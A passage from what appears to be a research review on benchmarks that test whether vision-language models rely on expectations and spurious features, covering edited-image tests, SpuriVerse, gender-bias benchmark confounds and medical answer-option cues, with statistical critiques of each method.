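| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 13.2% |
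| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8% | 15.2% |

The models lost 25 to 40 points without any change to the images, about as much as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost on PriVE-Bench's edited images. Score differences between benchmarks with different questions are therefore weak evidence of how models handle unusual images.

Singla and colleagues describe phrasing as the controlled variable, but the new questions also ask about different and often harder things. Reviewers corrected 42.8% of the reference answers to the fourth kind of question. The drop in scores therefore reflects changes in what the questions ask as well as how they are worded. The higher scores on the original questions do not show that models could answer them from the text alone, since the six smaller open models answered only 5% to 9% of them correctly without the images.

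### Whether models register the altered detail

A model may answer "four legs" for a five-legged animal because its vision encoder failed to detect the extra leg, or because general knowledge outweighed the encoder's output. Vo and colleagues investigated this in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The complete model scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. However, if only the images of five-legged animals were edited, the classifier may have relied on traces of editing.

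Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, avoided this problem by redrawing the pictures. They trained an image decoder to redraw ordinary photographs from only the image information left after a model's last layer. They then gave it the information from pictures of altered animals, which it had not been trained on. The unusual number of legs was visible in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures. Yet the three models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3.5-4B, answered almost none of the questions about these animals correctly, so they had encoded the extra leg but did not use it in their answers.

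The same paper introduces WhatIfVis, a benchmark in which a model is told to answer each question once from the image only and once from general knowledge, ignoring the image. Li and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families and found errors under both instructions. In one example, the picture shows a watermelon with a red rind. A model told to ignore the image and give the rind's colour still answered "red". Models may therefore rely too much on general knowledge, but they may also follow the image when told not to. PriVE-Bench cannot detect the second kind of error, because its correct answers always match the image.

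Worked examples in the prompt can make models rely more on the image and less on their expectations. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed 16 pictures with correct answers before each question. Where possible, half of the pictures were ordinary and half were edited to conflict with expectations. The largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points of accuracy on edited images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on edited images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy on both kinds of image should have risen by similar amounts.

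Wang and colleagues also blocked the parts of a model's image data that represented the familiar subject, such as "peacock", without giving the model any examples. This raised Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%, more than blocking the same number of parts at random did. Recognising the animal had evidently contributed to the wrong counts.

### Results on newer models

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, another benchmark of images that defy expectations. A language model wrote captions for unusual scenes, such as a black banana or a wooden boat in a bathroom, and an image generator made pictures from the captions. The best closed model answered about 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 96.04% for people.

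Lin and colleagues report that models scored about 37% lower on the unusual scenes than on regular image tasks. But these scenes aren't paired with ordinary ones that differ in only one detail, so other differences between the tasks may account for part of the gap. PriVE-Bench's pairs allow a more direct comparison, despite the problem with its prompts.

Two other projects from 2026 automatically edited photographs so that the answer changed, without requiring the new image to be unusual. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) gave models a question, an answer and two similar images, and asked which image supported the answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were reliable, while Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were close to guessing. GPT-5.4 also checked the edited pairs in the team's data pipeline, which may have favoured it. The result shows that the strongest models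 tested could detect small, decisive changes, but the test did not measure how they would answer when such changes conflict with general knowledge.

In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) built CWBench by using one model to plan each edit, another to carry it out, and a third to check that the answer had changed. The small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 47.6% pair accuracy on 594 pairs, and training on 2,365 similar pairs raised this to 65.8%. The trained model beat DeepSeek-V4.1, which has 552 billion parameters, by 22.4 points. That puts DeepSeek-V4.1 at about 43%, so the small model was already ahead before the training.

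### Where image generators fail

Image generators can drift back to the familiar form too. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. If such an image enters a benchmark with "five" as the correct answer, a model that counts the rings correctly gets the item wrong, and the scoring treats its answer as a prior-following error. If this happens in a share *f* of the images, a model that reads every image correctly will have

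accuracy = 1 − *f*

prior-following error rate = *f*

When an edit fails, the result therefore looks exactly like the behaviour the test is meant to detect. Failed edits cannot explain the results on Vo and colleagues' animal images, because people who saw the images for two seconds gave the expected wrong answer only 5% of the time.

A generator may also produce an ambiguous image, such as one where a fifth leg could be a shadow. Vo and colleagues rejected low-quality or disputable images. The questions can be flawed too. Reviewers for ContraSense had to remove some that could be answered without the image, such as "What color is the green tiger in the image?"

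Quality checks discard a large share of edited images. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to propose edits and the image editor Nano Banana 2 to make them. GPT-5.4 then rejected images with blurring, broken outlines, implausible lighting or changes outside the relevant region, and the researchers reviewed the uncertain cases. They kept about 700 of 2,000 candidates, or 35%. Edits that contradict general knowledge may fail even more often, because they also contradict the patterns the image generator has learned.

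Lin and colleagues started with 18,000 generated images and ended with 4,698 questions, with up to six per image, so they kept between 783 and 4,698 images (4% to 26%). The acceptance rate for Xu and colleagues' edits falls outside this range, but the two teams used different criteria and tools.

Searching existing images for suitable pairs can be even less productive. Charts, diagrams and some other images are hard to edit without breaking them, so Xu and colleagues looked for similar images with different answers. They kept 6,300 of more than 200,000 candidates, or about 3%.

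Even successful edits can leave traces that make an image harder for a model to interpret. If the ordinary images are photographs and the unusual ones come from a generator, a fall in accuracy may be due to those traces rather than the conflict with expectations. Wang and colleagues therefore had Gemini generate or regenerate the ordinary images as well. Two annotators then labelled each image without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept an image only if both chose that answer. PriVE-Bench doesn't control for generation traces in this way, since more than half of its non-medical originals come from the web.

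### When following an expectation is reasonable

An expectation is useful when an image is unclear. Li and colleagues, who made WhatIfVis, recall that the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception itself as a form of inference in the nineteenth century. Bayes' rule shows how an expectation and an image should combine. For a choice between four and five legs, it gives

P(five | image) ÷ P(four | image) = [P(image | five) ÷ P(image | four)] × [P(five) ÷ P(four)]

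Suppose that one in 10,000 pictures of dogs shows a fifth leg, and that a blurred picture is 1,000 times more likely to look the way it does if it shows five legs than if it shows four. The odds are then about 10 to 1 in favour of four, even though the picture is evidence for five. If a sharper picture raises the factor of 1,000 to a million, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of five.

When an image is too blurred to show an alteration clearly, it is sensible to give the answer that would be right for the unaltered image. A test made up entirely of altered images always marks that answer wrong, but it can only count as an error if the alteration is clear. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, people also gave the answer that fit the unaltered animal 34% of the time when they saw the altered one for only 0.2 seconds. The models had no such time limit, so their wrong answers about the animals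 are hard to excuse on these grounds.

The case is weaker for the car logos, on which the models scored 0.4%, compared with 17.6% for the shoe logos. The emblem takes up a small part of the picture, and the smallest versions of the pictures are only 384 pixels along the longer side. Without a test on people, it is unclear how many of the altered emblems provide enough evidence to outweigh the expectation.

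Bayes' rule suggests another explanation for the gains from worked examples. If half of the examples show an unusual number of legs, a model has reason to treat such animals as common. The last ratio in the formula then rises to about 1, and even the blurred picture favours five legs by 1,000 to 1. The model's answers on edited images would improve even if it examined them no better than before. On counting, the two largest Qwen3-VL models gained 29 to 33 points on edited images but lost 6 to 7 on ordinary ones. This might happen if the examples had led them to expect unusual images. On the other four tasks, accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 4 points, so the models must have had enough evidence in the images to tell edited ones from ordinary ones.

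When an image is ambiguous, the best response may be that there seem to be four legs but the picture is not clear enough to be sure. PriVE-Bench would put such a noncommittal answer in the "other" category, along with wrong answers.

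## Tracing errors to a particular spurious feature

If a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, the answer suggests that it relied on how many legs dogs usually have. Most errors are less informative. A model that calls the weather rainy in a picture of a sunny street may have relied on a person's umbrella, or it may have misjudged the light. To attribute the error to the umbrella, a researcher has to show that the error is less common without it and that no other change explains the difference.

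### SpuriVerse: working back from GPT-4o's errors

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in the errors that GPT-4o made on four existing benchmarks, including NaturalBench:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then received its wrong answers along with the correct ones and proposed spurious features that might have misled it. This step left 1,717 candidates.
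3. Two members of the team reviewed the candidates, refined the proposed features where necessary and kept 194.
4. GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence scene descriptions for each question. The correct answer was the same for both, but only one scene included the feature. The image generator Stable Diffusion made ten images from each description, and people checked them.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all 20 images. A case stayed in the benchmark if at least one model was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature than without it.

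This left 124 cases, each of which Yang and colleagues count as a different kind of spurious correlation. For example, a model may say that a person walking with ski poles is skiing, or that someone near a lake is wet. Other cases fit the description less well, such as mistaking a mannequin for a real person, because the error is about the object itself and there is no separate feature to remove.

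The prompt in step 2 stated that the error was "most likely due to spurious correlation", so GPT-4o would have produced such explanations whether or not they were true. The reviewers rejected nearly nine in ten of these explanations, but they too were judging plausibility, so the real test of each feature is step 5.

Ten images per group is a small sample for that test. Suppose a feature has no effect, and a model is right about half of the images in both groups. The chance that it scores at least 30 points lower with the feature is still 13%. With three independent models, the chance that at least one does so is

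1 − (1 − 0.132)³ ≈ 35%

On these assumptions, up to about 37 of the 124 cases could have passed by chance. The true number is probably lower, because the three models tend to fail on the same images and chance differences are smaller when accuracy is far from 50%. Retesting on new images would identify which cases passed by chance, but Yang and colleagues do not report doing this.

The two groups of images can also differ in ways other than the feature. The generator made each image from scratch, and adding an element to the description tends to make the scene more crowded. If adding an irrelevant object of the same size lowered accuracy just as much, that would be evidence against the named feature as the cause. Yang and colleagues did not include this control.

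### Scores and fine-tuning on SpuriVerse

The table shows results for seven of the 15 models. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The new images are the generated images that include the feature.

| | Original questions | New images | Random benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
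| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model scored below chance on the original questions, but GPT-4o's score is low by design because these are questions it had already got wrong. This also lowers the scores of models that make similar errors, though by less. The scores are also unstable because there are only 124 original questions. Llama-3.2-11B tied for first place with 37.9% in the June 2025 preprint by Yang and colleagues but scored 25.3% in the final version.

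Yang and colleagues attribute the 33-to-52-point gap between the new images and the random questions to the spurious features. But the random questions are about other things and may be easier. A cleaner comparison would ask the same questions about images with and without the feature, using the 12 models that took no part in the selection. The table of scores has no column for images without the feature.

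Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on four-fifths of the 124 kinds and tested them on the rest. Each cell gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-11B first and Qwen2.5-VL-7B second.

| Fine-tuned on | Original questions, unseen kinds | New images, unseen kinds | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6%, 35.2% | 39.2%, 41.9% | 73.4%, 81.2% |
| Random questions | 48.8%, 34.4% | 51.4%, 38.2% | 71.2%, 79.8% |
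| Original questions | 59.2%, 45.6% | 60.5%, 45.1% | 66.5%, 81.4% |
| New images | 80.0%, 78.4% | 79.1%, 75.6% | 56.8%, 67.2% |
| New images and random questions | 71.2%, 64.8% | 68.9%, 64.6% | 64.7%, 74.5% |

Training on the new images roughly doubled accuracy on kinds of correlation absent from training. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features. They suggest that accuracy on random questions fell because the models had relied on shortcuts to answer those too.

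A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that fine-tuning teaches models to favor option B. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that B is the correct answer to more than 60% of SpuriVerse's questions, so a model that learned only to choose B would score over 60% on the unseen kinds. Answer positions don't explain the low scores before training, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored only 37.5% when Ye and colleagues shuffled the options. But they did not repeat the fine-tuning with shuffled options.

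The models could also have learned to reject the obvious answer, since SpuriVerse contains only cases where that answer is wrong. If all the questions have either two or four options, the 40.7% chance rate implies that about 63% have two. On a two-option question, a model that is usually wrong can improve by reversing its answer. Doing so would lower accuracy on random questions, as happened here. Neither rule alone is likely to reach 80%, but together they could account for much of the gain. Testing the fine-tuned models on the images without the feature would help check this, because the obvious answer is correct there and a model that had learned to reject it would do badly.

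Ye and colleagues tried another way of blocking the influence of the scene. In their system, a text-only language model must get its information about the image by sending simple questions, such as whether there is a bicycle, to a vision-language model. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering, this raised the SpuriVerse score from 37.5% to 46.3%, and to 53.8% after they trained the language model to write better questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could evidently report many of the facts needed for a correct answer. However, simply prompting it to reason step by step raised its score to 47.4%, so the gain before training may come from additional reasoning rather than from hiding the scene.

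Newer models do not necessarily rely less on surrounding objects. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) altered these objects and found that Qwen2.5-VL could be markedly more susceptible than the older LLaVA-NeXT. It attributes the difference to larger training sets. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) found that, across 194 CLIP-type models, the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness to spurious features more reliably than model scale did.

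### When the benchmark measures the background

A spurious feature can also distort a benchmark that is meant to measure something other than accuracy. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections of photographs with gender labels: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. To measure bias, researchers ask a model gender-neutral questions about each person, such as "Is this person selfish?", and compare the answers:

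gap = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women

The gap is meant to measure how the model responds to gender, but it can also reflect the different settings in which men and women appear. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question for 60% of indoor photographs and 40% of outdoor ones, regardless of who is in them. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men are indoors, the model answers "yes" for 54% of the women and 50% of the men, so the benchmark reports a gap of 4 points even though the model ignores gender.

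Hirota and colleagues first checked whether such imbalances exist, by training classifiers to predict gender from one feature at a time. The colour classifier, for example, received only an 8-by-8-pixel version of each photograph, and the background classifier a version with the person blacked out. They then altered each feature and measured the percentage change in the bias score. The last two columns give results for COCO-gender.

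| Feature | Accuracy of predicting gender from it, four benchmarks | Edit | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, weak and strong edit | CLIP ViT-B/32, weak and strong edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 71–81% | 10% or 30% of objects blacked out | 31%, 56% | 12%, 23% |
| Background | 58–66% | Blurred | 166%, 176% | 14%, 13% |
| Colour | 56–68% | Hue shifted | 6%, 12% | 1%, 3% |
| Lighting | 50–60% | Brightness shifted | 1%, 8% | 0.5%, 1% |

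The largest percentage changes come from small initial gaps. In the appendix by Hirota and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision originally answered "yes" 1.1 points more often for women than for men on COCO-gender. After a weak blur, the gap was 3.0 points, an increase of 166% but only 1.9 points. A single signed gap can be small because gaps on different questions cancel out, for instance if a model answers "yes" more often for women when asked whether the person is friendly, and more often for men when asked whether the person is arrogant.

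Small shifts can change a ranking when models score close together. On FACET, Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap of the five models that Hirota and colleagues compared, at 0.65 points. When they blacked out 20% of the objects, its gap rose to 1.20 points, the second largest. Someone choosing the least biased model would have chosen differently after edits that had nothing to do with gender. The tables include no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable either ranking is.

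Two other explanations would weaken the case that the models responded to the named features. The edits could have made a person's gender harder to recognise, or the models could have reacted to any damage to the image. Hirota and colleagues tested the first explanation with human viewers, who still identified the labelled gender in at least 99.5% of strongly edited photographs.

For the second, they point to lighting, which is only weakly related to gender and had little effect. But a slight change in brightness damages an image much less than black patches or a blurred background. Blacking out patches of the same size that contain no objects would be a better control, but they don't report one. Their mathematical argument doesn't replace this control, because it assumes that an edit preserves the overall distribution of the feature, whereas blacking out objects makes them rarer and blurring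 removes sharp backgrounds altogether.

Comparing the benchmarks gives better evidence. On three of them, lighting predicts gender about as well as chance, and editing the brightness changed no CLIP-type model's bias score by more than 3%. On PHASE, where lighting predicts gender 60% of the time, the same edit changed one model's score by 13%. The edit damaged the images equally, so the relation between lighting and gender is a likely reason for the difference, though the photographs also differ in other ways.

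Hirota and colleagues mainly report the size of the changes, but their direction is also informative. The appendix gives scores for five CLIP-type models on four benchmarks at three strengths of each edit, or 60 comparisons per feature. The score measures how unequal the numbers of men and women are among the 1,000 photographs that best match a gender-neutral description. Blacking out objects lowered measured bias in 59 of the 60 comparisons, as expected if the objects had been contributing to the stereotyped choices. Blurring the background raised it in 59 of 60. The backgrounds may have been hiding part of the models' response to the people, or the blur itself may have affected the scores. Under either explanation, removing the background would not simply subtract a spurious contribution and leave the true bias.

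Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing a model's sensitivity to such edits along with its bias score. This would warn readers about unstable scores, but a stable score could still be wrong if the benchmark contains a spurious feature that nobody thought to alter.

### Medical questions with several routes to the answer

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the features of medical multiple-choice questions that can lead to a correct answer. They gave models different parts of 7,706 questions from six datasets. The results are averages over 13 configurations of open models, which include some models both with and without extended reasoning.

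| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options (text only) | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Guessing | about 22% |

The image added 14 points when the models had only the options, but 9 points when they also had the question, so some of the information in the images is evidently in the text as well. As with other text-only baselines, the score of 53.96% does not show that models with access to the image ignored it. It also does not show that they used a shortcut, since a doctor would use the patient's history too. Relying on the options is more suspicious, because nothing in them should reveal which one is correct.

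Wang and colleagues tested three cues in the answer options. In some questions, the correct option was the longest. In others, it was the only one with a particular kind of wording about location, source or procedure. In a third group, words such as "always" or "only" made a wrong option easy to reject. GPT-5.4 rewrote the options to weaken each cue while keeping the correct answer the same. For the length cue, it left the correct option unchanged and lengthened one or two wrong ones.

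Accuracy fell after all three kinds of edit. But this is weak evidence that the models used the cue, because clumsy rewriting could make a question harder in general. If that were the cause, errors should spread across all the wrong options. If a model favors longer options, it should choose the lengthened option more often and the other wrong options less often. Wang and colleagues tested this by recording which option each of 17 model configurations chose, over 20 runs per question.

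| Cue removed | Question pairs | Change in accuracy | Edited wrong options | Other wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 306 | −6.6 points | +9.5 | −2.9 |
| Location and similar wording | 101 (46 in the last two columns) | −4.8 | +2.6 | −0.7 |
| Absolute wording | 101 | −3.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |

In the length test, the lengthened wrong options gained about 6.6 points from the correct answer and 2.9 from the other wrong options. General difficulty can explain the first shift but not the second, because it would not make a model choose the unchanged wrong options less often. The average drop in accuracy cannot distinguish general difficulty from a preference for longer options, because it would have been the same if the errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options.

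The evidence is weaker for the other two cues. The losses of the untouched options are small enough, or almost small enough, to be due to chance. Some edits in the location questions also made a wrong option the longest. When Wang and colleagues left these out, the edited options still gained 2.7 points relative to the untouched ones.

A lengthened option could also attract choices because the added words make it more medically convincing, and the direction of the errors cannot rule this out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ran a reverse test in which GPT-5.6 Sol shortened only the correct option. Shown only the options, the models chose the correct one 6.8 points less often. In the 71 cases where the correct option was no longer the longest, the longest wrong option gained 4.8 points. The wrong option's text had not changed, so it cannot have become more convincing in itself,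 though the shortened answer may have lost some useful detail.

They also had 21 pairs in which the supposedly edited text was identical to the original. On these pairs, the rate of correct choices changed by only 0.3 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to have caused the larger shifts. Medical experts accepted 142 of 150 sampled rewrites as valid and had minor concerns about the other eight.

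Individual models differed from these averages. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model, lost only 1.8 points without the length cue, which could be due to chance. Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7 points.

### Arrows and patient details

The same method is harder to apply to cues in the image. Medical images often contain arrows or circles marking the relevant finding. Wang and colleagues removed these from 200 images and compared the answers. GPT-5.4 and MedGemma-27B scored almost as well without them, while GPT-5.4 mini lost 3.6 points and Qwen3.5-35B lost 3.8.

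Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge whether a model's explanation had relied on the mark. The MedGemma models' explanations relied on it in 41% of cases, but the models' average accuracy rose slightly without the marks. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of what its answer depended on. They also counted how often a model that had cited a mark went from right to wrong after the mark was removed. As in the object-removal experiments, that count includes answers that would have changed anyway, so the net change in accuracy is a safer measure. Removing an arrow can also damage the image beneath it. Experts checked 46 of the edited images for this and found 45 valid. An edit of equal size that left the arrow in place would test how editing itself affects the models, but Wang and colleagues report no such control.

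To test cues in the question text, Wang and colleagues removed or generalised details such as a patient's ethnicity, housing or occupation in 302 questions where these seemed unnecessary. The average effect was small, from a loss of 1.3 points for the Qwen3.5 models to a gain of 0.3 for MedGemma, but such details can still have a large effect on single answers. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini correctly diagnosed sarcoidosis, a disease that can resemble tuberculosis on a scan. When the researchers added that the patient was uninsured and had little money, it changed its answer to tuberculosis and gave the patient's poverty as a reason. Because the added detail suggests tuberculosis, this change is stronger evidence that the detail caused the error than a switch to an unrelated disease would be. The researchers chose the case because it was striking, so it does not show how often this happens.

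### What remained after filtering

Wang and colleagues built MedQA-MM by selecting 1,000 questions from three of the six datasets and repairing them to weaken these cues. Text-only accuracy on it is 5.21%, far below chance, evidently because the selection kept many questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. Models even did slightly better with only the image and options (28.47%) than with the full input (26.59%).

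Three medical experts assigned a main cause to each of 70 errors on these questions. They attributed 29 to faulty questions or data, 21 to failures of reasoning, 15 to failures to understand the image, 3 to problems with the form or scoring of the response, and 2 to a shortcut or to fixing on an early impression. Wang and colleagues had already filtered out many shortcuts, so these counts do not estimate how often shortcuts cause errors on ordinary medical benchmarks.

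## What the experiments share, and what a fall in score can show

The main experiments all compare a model's answers on items that differ in some chosen detail. Their correct answers come from different sources, and each experiment leaves something unchecked.

| Experiment | What differs | Source of the correct answer | Did a model help select items? | Controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
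| Gardner and colleagues, NLVR2 | The sentence or one of two photographs | Expert annotators | No | Text-only and image-only models, on the original data | Altered items may be harder |
| Bitton and colleagues, GQA | An object or relation in the question | Scene graph | No | People answered original and altered questions | Errors in the graphs, changed balance of answers |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Objects missing from the photograph | Original answer, or one less for counts | No | People judged a sample of answers | No control for editing traces or unstable answers |
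| Hsieh and colleagues, SugarCrepe | Words in a caption | Human-written caption | Yes, two text-only scorers | Text-only scorers, people | Other text-only models still succeed |
| Li and colleagues, NaturalBench | Two similar photographs, neither edited | Two annotators who agreed | Yes, through the errors of CLIP-like models | Text-only model, random pairs, people | Paired photographs differ in many details |
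| Vo and colleagues | A familiar feature in a generated or drawn image | The planned change | Not through its errors | Unaltered images, images without backgrounds, people | People took the timed test only on the animals |
| Yang and colleagues, SpuriVerse | A suspected feature in a generated scene | The original benchmark | Yes, through errors of GPT-4o and two other models | Images without the feature | Small samples, scenes that differ in other ways |

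The source of the answer determines which labelling errors to expect, such as omissions in scene graphs or failed edits in generated images.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can reveal a model's errors but cannot show that it has no others, because nobody can write and label every possible variation of an item. The same is true of ordinary test sets.

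A model that answers a tenth of an item's possible variations wrongly will still pass a random set of three about 73% of the time (0.9³). Testing many such sets would reveal the error rate, but only for the kinds of edit they include. For example, Bitton and colleagues' program produces no questions about materials, so a model could pass all of its sets and still use the surrounding room to guess what a table is made of.

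If a model fails on a correctly labelled example, it has made a mistake, but the failure doesn't show why. The model may have used a shortcut, it may lack the skill being tested, or the edited input may look unlike anything in its training data. A fall in score can also come from wrong labels, or from edits that change how often each answer is correct. Telling any two of these explanations apart requires a different observation for each pair.

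| Explanations | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| Shortcut or weak skill | Remove the suspected feature but keep the correct answer. Errors from a shortcut should become rarer, while errors from a weak skill should remain. |
| Shortcut or wrong label | Have people answer without seeing the label. Errors from a shortcut also occur on items where people agree with the label. |
| Shortcut or unfamiliar input | Make a similar edit that keeps both the correct answer and the suspected feature. The shortcut still works, but an unfamiliar input still causes errors. |
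| Shortcut or changed balance | Give both sets the same share of each answer. A fall caused only by the balance disappears. |
| Weak skill or wrong label | Have people answer the items. If they agree with the labels, the labels are not the problem. |
| Weak skill or unfamiliar input | Test the same skill on unedited items. A weak skill causes errors there too. |
| Weak skill or changed balance | Compare accuracy separately for each correct answer. If only the balance changed, these accuracies stay the same. |
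| Wrong label or unfamiliar input | Show people the items. They reject a wrong label but can accept a correct one for an odd-looking image. |
| Wrong label or changed balance | Correct the labels in a sample and score it again. A fall caused by the balance remains. |
| Unfamiliar input or changed balance | Put the originals through the same editor without changing their content. This keeps the balance but makes the inputs equally unfamiliar. |

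Several explanations can be true at once. A model that is weak at a skill is more likely to rely on a shortcut, so removing the misleading feature may fix only some of its errors.

A change in the balance of "yes" and "no" answers can produce a large fall by itself. For example, a model might be right on 90% of questions whose answer is "yes" and 50% of those whose answer is "no". If 70% of the original answers are "yes", it scores 78%. If the edits reverse every answer, it scores 62%, although its accuracy on each kind of question is unchanged. Its balanced accuracy is 70% on both sets.

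Mirroring a photograph avoids some of these problems because it swaps "left" and "right" in the correct answer without erasing or generating anything. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models, including Qwen3-VL-4B, had similar accuracy on original and mirrored photographs, so mirroring does not seem to make the questions harder. But a model can have similar accuracy on both sets without changing its answers. A model that always answered "left" would score 50% on both if half of the original answers were "left".

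Testing several versions of the image can narrow down the cause further. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) keeps the question the same and compares the real image with a plain grey one, no image, a version with small patches shuffled, and a similar image that has a different correct answer. A model that does equally well without an image doesn't need the image for those questions. One that needs the image but does equally well with shuffled patches may rely on local texture instead of the layout. A model that gives the original answer for the similar image has missed the detail that changes the answer or failed to use it.

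### How wrong labels affect the scores

Wrong labels lower consistency more than accuracy. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect model gets all *k* altered items in a set marked correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*k*

If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all five altered items are labelled correctly is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It falls to 74% if the original item also counts and has the same error rate.

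| Wrong labels | One altered item | Three altered items | Five altered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |

Labeling errors are often not independent. A couch missing from a scene graph can lead to wrong labels for several questions about the same photograph. If all the wrong labels fell in the same 5% of sets, a perfect model would pass the other 95%.

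The effect on the gap between original and altered items is different. For yes/no questions, a model with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors. The second term on the left covers wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels. If both sets have the same error rate, a true fall of 20 points appears as 20 × (1 − 2*e*), or 18 points when *e* is 5%. Equal labelling errors therefore shrink the gap slightly. To create a gap where there is none, wrong labels have to be more common among the altered items.

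Faulty images may also be more common for some kinds of edit than for others. Wang and colleagues, who tested whether worked examples help models overcome their expectations, accepted 54.5% of the 936 images they generated to contradict those expectations. They accepted about 90% of the images with changes of colour or shape, but only 36.4% of those with changes in number. If reviewers accept every good image and miss one faulty image in 20, about 9% of the accepted counting images would be faulty, compared with less than 1% of the shape images. Faulty images could then explain part of a model's lower score on counting. However, some images were rejected because they were ambiguous or of poor quality, not because their labels were wrong.

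### Which correlations are spurious?

Even when the labels are perfect, researchers disagree about which correlations a model should ignore. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) distinguish three definitions of a spurious correlation in work on language. Under the first, a correlation is spurious if there is no good reason for it, as when the word "cat" is correlated with the answer that two sentences contradict each other. Under the second, it is spurious if it fails in new contexts. Under the third, which Gardner et al. (2021) proposed, every correlation between a single word and an answer is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews, because a review can also call a film "not amazing".

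Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words is not enough. In their example, a training set contains four short reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. But a model can memorise the pairs, and a model that has learned that "very good" is positive will get "not very good" wrong.

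Balancing combinations of words, as well as single words, can leave nothing to learn. Suppose the correct answer is 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they match. Neither digit alone predicts the answer, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs too would require each pair to appear equally often with both answers, and no model could learn the rule from such data. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes every spurious correlation and keeps enough information.

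They also doubt that such a level would be desirable. People leave much unsaid, so a reader needs default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would lack these defaults. Instead of more balancing, they recommend training data with richer contexts, models that can abstain or ask for clarification, and less fine-tuning on large datasets. They accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, and they say a model should not use social stereotypes as defaults.

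This argument is much weaker against contrast sets used only as tests, because it concerns what a model can learn from its training data, and a test doesn't change that data. A model can expect bananas to be yellow and still pass, as long as it answers "green" when the photograph clearly shows a green banana. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves recommend building large test sets instead of large training sets.

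A contrast set also does not have to balance every combination of features. The same question has a different answer for each of two images, so the correct answer still follows from the question and image together. The situation in the digit example would arise only if the same question about the same image had two correct answers.

The reply holds only under two conditions. First, the altered detail must be clear enough to outweigh a reasonable expectation; otherwise the test penalises sensible use of defaults. Second, researchers must use the test only for evaluation. If they train models to do well on it, what the models learn from that training matters again.

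### Methods tuned to a known test

VQA-CP shows what can happen when researchers design models to score well on a test of shortcuts. It rearranges the questions in VQA v2 so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For many types, the answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, exploited this with a program that ignores the image and guesses. It recognises the type of question from its first few words and picks each answer with a probability proportional to

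1 ÷ (share of that answer in training)

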